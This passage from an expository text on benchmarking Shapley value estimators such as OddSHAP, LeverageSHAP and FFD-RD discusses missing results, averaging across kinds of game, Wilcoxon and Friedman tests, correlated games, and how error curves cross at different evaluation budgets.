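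PolySHAP-3 also has the lower geometric mean error, about a fifth of LeverageSHAP's, but only because its error on Estate is about 1,000 times smaller. Over the other three games, its geometric mean error is 12% higher than LeverageSHAP's. With so few games, reporting the four ratios is clearer than summarising them.

An average over games should include only the games on which every compared method has a result. If some results are missing, the benchmark needs two tables. One covers all the games but only the methods that ran on every game, and the other covers all the methods but only the games on which they all ran. A separate column should list each method's failures and their cause, such as an unmet minimum budget, a time limit or a lack of memory.

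How much a method's failures matter depends on the size of the user's model. With 60 features, a full PolySHAP-3 has more coefficients than there are evaluations at this budget, so someone with a model of that size can't use it. Ranking it last on the four games it missed would raise its average rank to at least 6.1, but that penalty would be irrelevant to someone whose model has 15 features.

A missing result can also leave a strong competitor out of the comparison. FFD-RD has a fixed budget that grows with the square of the number of features, and the table of results at about 100 evaluations per feature has no entry for it on IL60 and CG60. Fumagalli and colleagues found that FFD-RD, at its own budget, was more accurate than OddSHAP on both games. Two of OddSHAP's four first places are therefore on games where the table doesn't compare it with FFD-RD.

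An estimator can also fail on some instances of a game. The bias-corrected version of FFD-RD has results on only two games. In each game, its mean, median and both quartiles are equal to one another, as they would be if only one instance had produced a result. A table should give the number of instances behind every entry.

One way to combine results is to count the games on which each method's error is within a stated factor of the lowest error. If a method produces no result on a game, that game doesn't add to its count, so there is no need to invent a rank for the failure.

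| Method | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 10 | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| RegressionMSR | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| PolySHAP-3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| FFD-RD | 1 | 2 | 4 |

### Averages over different kinds of game

FFD-RD's average rank of 5.75 doesn't reflect how it performed on any one model. It came third and first on the two tree models it ran on, and ninth and tenth on the two neural networks. To find out why, Fumagalli and colleagues used 100,000 evaluations per game to estimate how much of the game's variation comes from interactions of each size. Interactions among more than five features were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the networks, which violates FFD-RD's assumption.

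The same problem arises on a larger scale when a benchmark mixes applications. In 2024, Muschalik and colleagues compared the estimators then available in *shapiq* on its 100 benchmarks and found that the best method depended on the application. Regression methods, including KernelSHAP and its extensions with interactions, did best on local explanations, explanations of model uncertainty and unsupervised feature importance. Stratified methods, which group coalitions by size, did best on valuing training data and choosing models for an ensemble. These two families scored best on both MSE and precision@5, and permutation sampling and MSR ranked in the middle.

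Muschalik and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that grouping coalitions by size, as Stratified SVARM does, helps more in data valuation than in local explanations, because a model trained on more data usually performs better.

The other explanation is that games differ in how many players interact at once. Muschalik and colleagues had stored the value of every coalition, so they could split each game exactly into the separate effects of individual players, pairs, triples and so on. Local explanation games consisted mainly of interactions among a few players, which a linear or low-order regression can handle. Data valuation games had more interactions among larger groups, and regression methods were less accurate on them.

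These results predate RegressionMSR, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ProxySHAP, so they no longer show which estimator is best for local explanations. Part of the pattern still holds in the OddSHAP experiments, where SVARM's error is 1.6 to 109 times that of the regression method LeverageSHAP on all eight games. But LeverageSHAP's error is 1.7 to 667 times that of OddSHAP. The newer methods are more accurate because they model interactions that a linear regression leaves out.

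That might also help with data valuation, where large interactions matter more, but the papers that introduced these four methods tested them on local explanations and synthetic games. The stratified methods lead on data valuation, but they have not been compared with these four methods there.

A single average over all the *shapiq* benchmarks would depend on how many there are of each kind. Suppose a regression method had half the error of a stratified one on the 28 local and tree explanation benchmarks and twice the error on the other 72. The geometric mean of the error ratios would be $2^{0.72-0.28} = 1.36$, which suggests that the regression method is worse, although it halves the error for explaining predictions. Averaging separately for each application avoids this problem.

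### Testing a difference across games

The standard errors in the previous section describe uncertainty within one game. For a claim that one estimator is generally better than another, the sample is the set of games, and each game contributes one paired result.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, compares two methods. We take the log ratio of their errors on each game, rank the log ratios by absolute value from 1 for the smallest, and add up the ranks of the games that favour each method. If the methods were equally good, with log ratios symmetric around zero, the two sums would tend to be similar.

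OddSHAP has a higher error than RegressionMSR on two of the eight games, ViT16 and DistilBERT, where the differences in error are smallest. The ranks of these two differences sum to 3, and the ranks of the other six sum to 33. Of the 256 equally likely sign patterns, 10 are at least this uneven, so the p-value is 0.039. Counting only the six wins out of eight gives a p-value of 0.29, because the count doesn't reflect how small the two losses are.

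The test should use log ratios, not differences in raw MSE. With raw differences, the units again affect the ranking of the games, and the p-value rises to 0.078.

For more than two methods, the Friedman test uses average ranks. With $K$ methods, $J$ games and average ranks $\bar R_1, \dots, \bar R_K$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12J}{K(K+1)}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar R_k^2 - \frac{K(K+1)^2}{4}\Bigr).$$

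The Friedman statistic is zero if all the average ranks are equal and reaches $J(K-1)$ if every game orders the methods identically. For the eight methods with complete results, it is 51 out of a possible 56, far above the 5% threshold of about 14. This shows that the methods aren't all equally good, which was already clear because MSR and FourierSHAP are near the bottom on almost every game. When the test is restricted to OddSHAP, RegressionMSR and LeverageSHAP, the statistic is 9, which is also above the 5% threshold, now about 6.

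A significant Friedman test doesn't identify which methods differ, so researchers usually follow it with tests of individual pairs, corrected for the number of pairs. Eight games are too few to do this with the Wilcoxon test, because its p-value can't fall below 2/256, or 0.0078, even if one method wins every game. Comparing all eight methods means testing 28 pairs, and the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, then requires a p-value below 0.0018, which would take at least 11 games. Comparing only OddSHAP with the other seven methods requires a p-value below 0.0071, which would take at least nine.

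### Related games count for less

Both tests assume that the games are independent draws from some population. Benchmarks rarely meet this condition, because researchers choose games that are convenient to compute, and many of them share a dataset, a type of model or a removal method. In the collection that Fumagalli and colleagues used for PolySHAP, ViT9 and ViT16 both explain vision transformers on ImageNet photographs, with different numbers of patches. An estimator that does well on one of these games will probably do well on the other.

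Counting related games separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a method wins on all five of five independent games, which gives a p-value of 0.0625. If the experimenter adds a second, nearly identical version of each game, the method wins on all ten and the p-value falls to 0.002, although the new games add almost no information.

To reduce this effect, we can average the log ratios of games that share a dataset and run the test on the averages. Games can also be related through the type of model they explain. Six of OddSHAP's eight games explain boosted trees, which may favour methods with a tree proxy, and the other two explain neural networks. OddSHAP's error is about 12 times lower than RegressionMSR's on the tree games (by geometric mean) and 39% higher on the two networks. The p-value of 0.039 therefore mostly reflects a consistent lead on one type of model.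 Grouping by model type would leave only two groups, with OddSHAP ahead in one and behind in the other, so no test could support a general claim that OddSHAP is better.

When the games are few and related, a table of ratios by model type and application is more informative than a p-value. A significance test becomes useful with a few dozen datasets, if each contributes one result. The 54 datasets that Thies and colleagues assembled would be enough to test differences within the tabular games, but not within the two molecule datasets.

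### Rankings at other budgets

OddSHAP's average rank of 1.50 applies to budgets of 74 to 115 evaluations per feature. Below ten evaluations per feature, it ties with the tree proxy by design. Fumagalli and colleagues claim the best accuracy for OddSHAP only at larger budgets, and report that it is comparable to RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP at small budgets.

Error curves cross because methods differ in how fast they improve. Suppose an unbiased estimator has an MSE of $1/m$, and a proxy method with less noise but a permanent bias has an MSE of $0.2/m + 0.0001$.

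| Budget | Unbiased estimator | Proxy method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00030 |
| 8,000 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00011 |

The proxy method has less than a third of the other method's error at 1,000 evaluations but more than twice its error at 20,000, so which method does better in a benchmark depends on the budget.

Real estimators show the same pattern. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions and keeps only their strongest interaction terms, without a residual correction. Witter and colleagues report that it outperforms KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature but does worse at moderate and larger budgets. Thies and colleagues describe a similar pattern for interaction estimates before ProxySHAP, when ProxySPEX performed best at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP, performed best at large ones.

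It is therefore best to choose several budgets before the experiment, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 evaluations per feature, and to report the geometric mean ratio at each one. The games should be the same at every budget. Otherwise, a method that can't run on large games at small budgets would appear to change in accuracy when only the games had changed. Averaging the ranks over all four budgets would hide the budgets at which one method overtakes another, which a user with a fixed budget needs to know.
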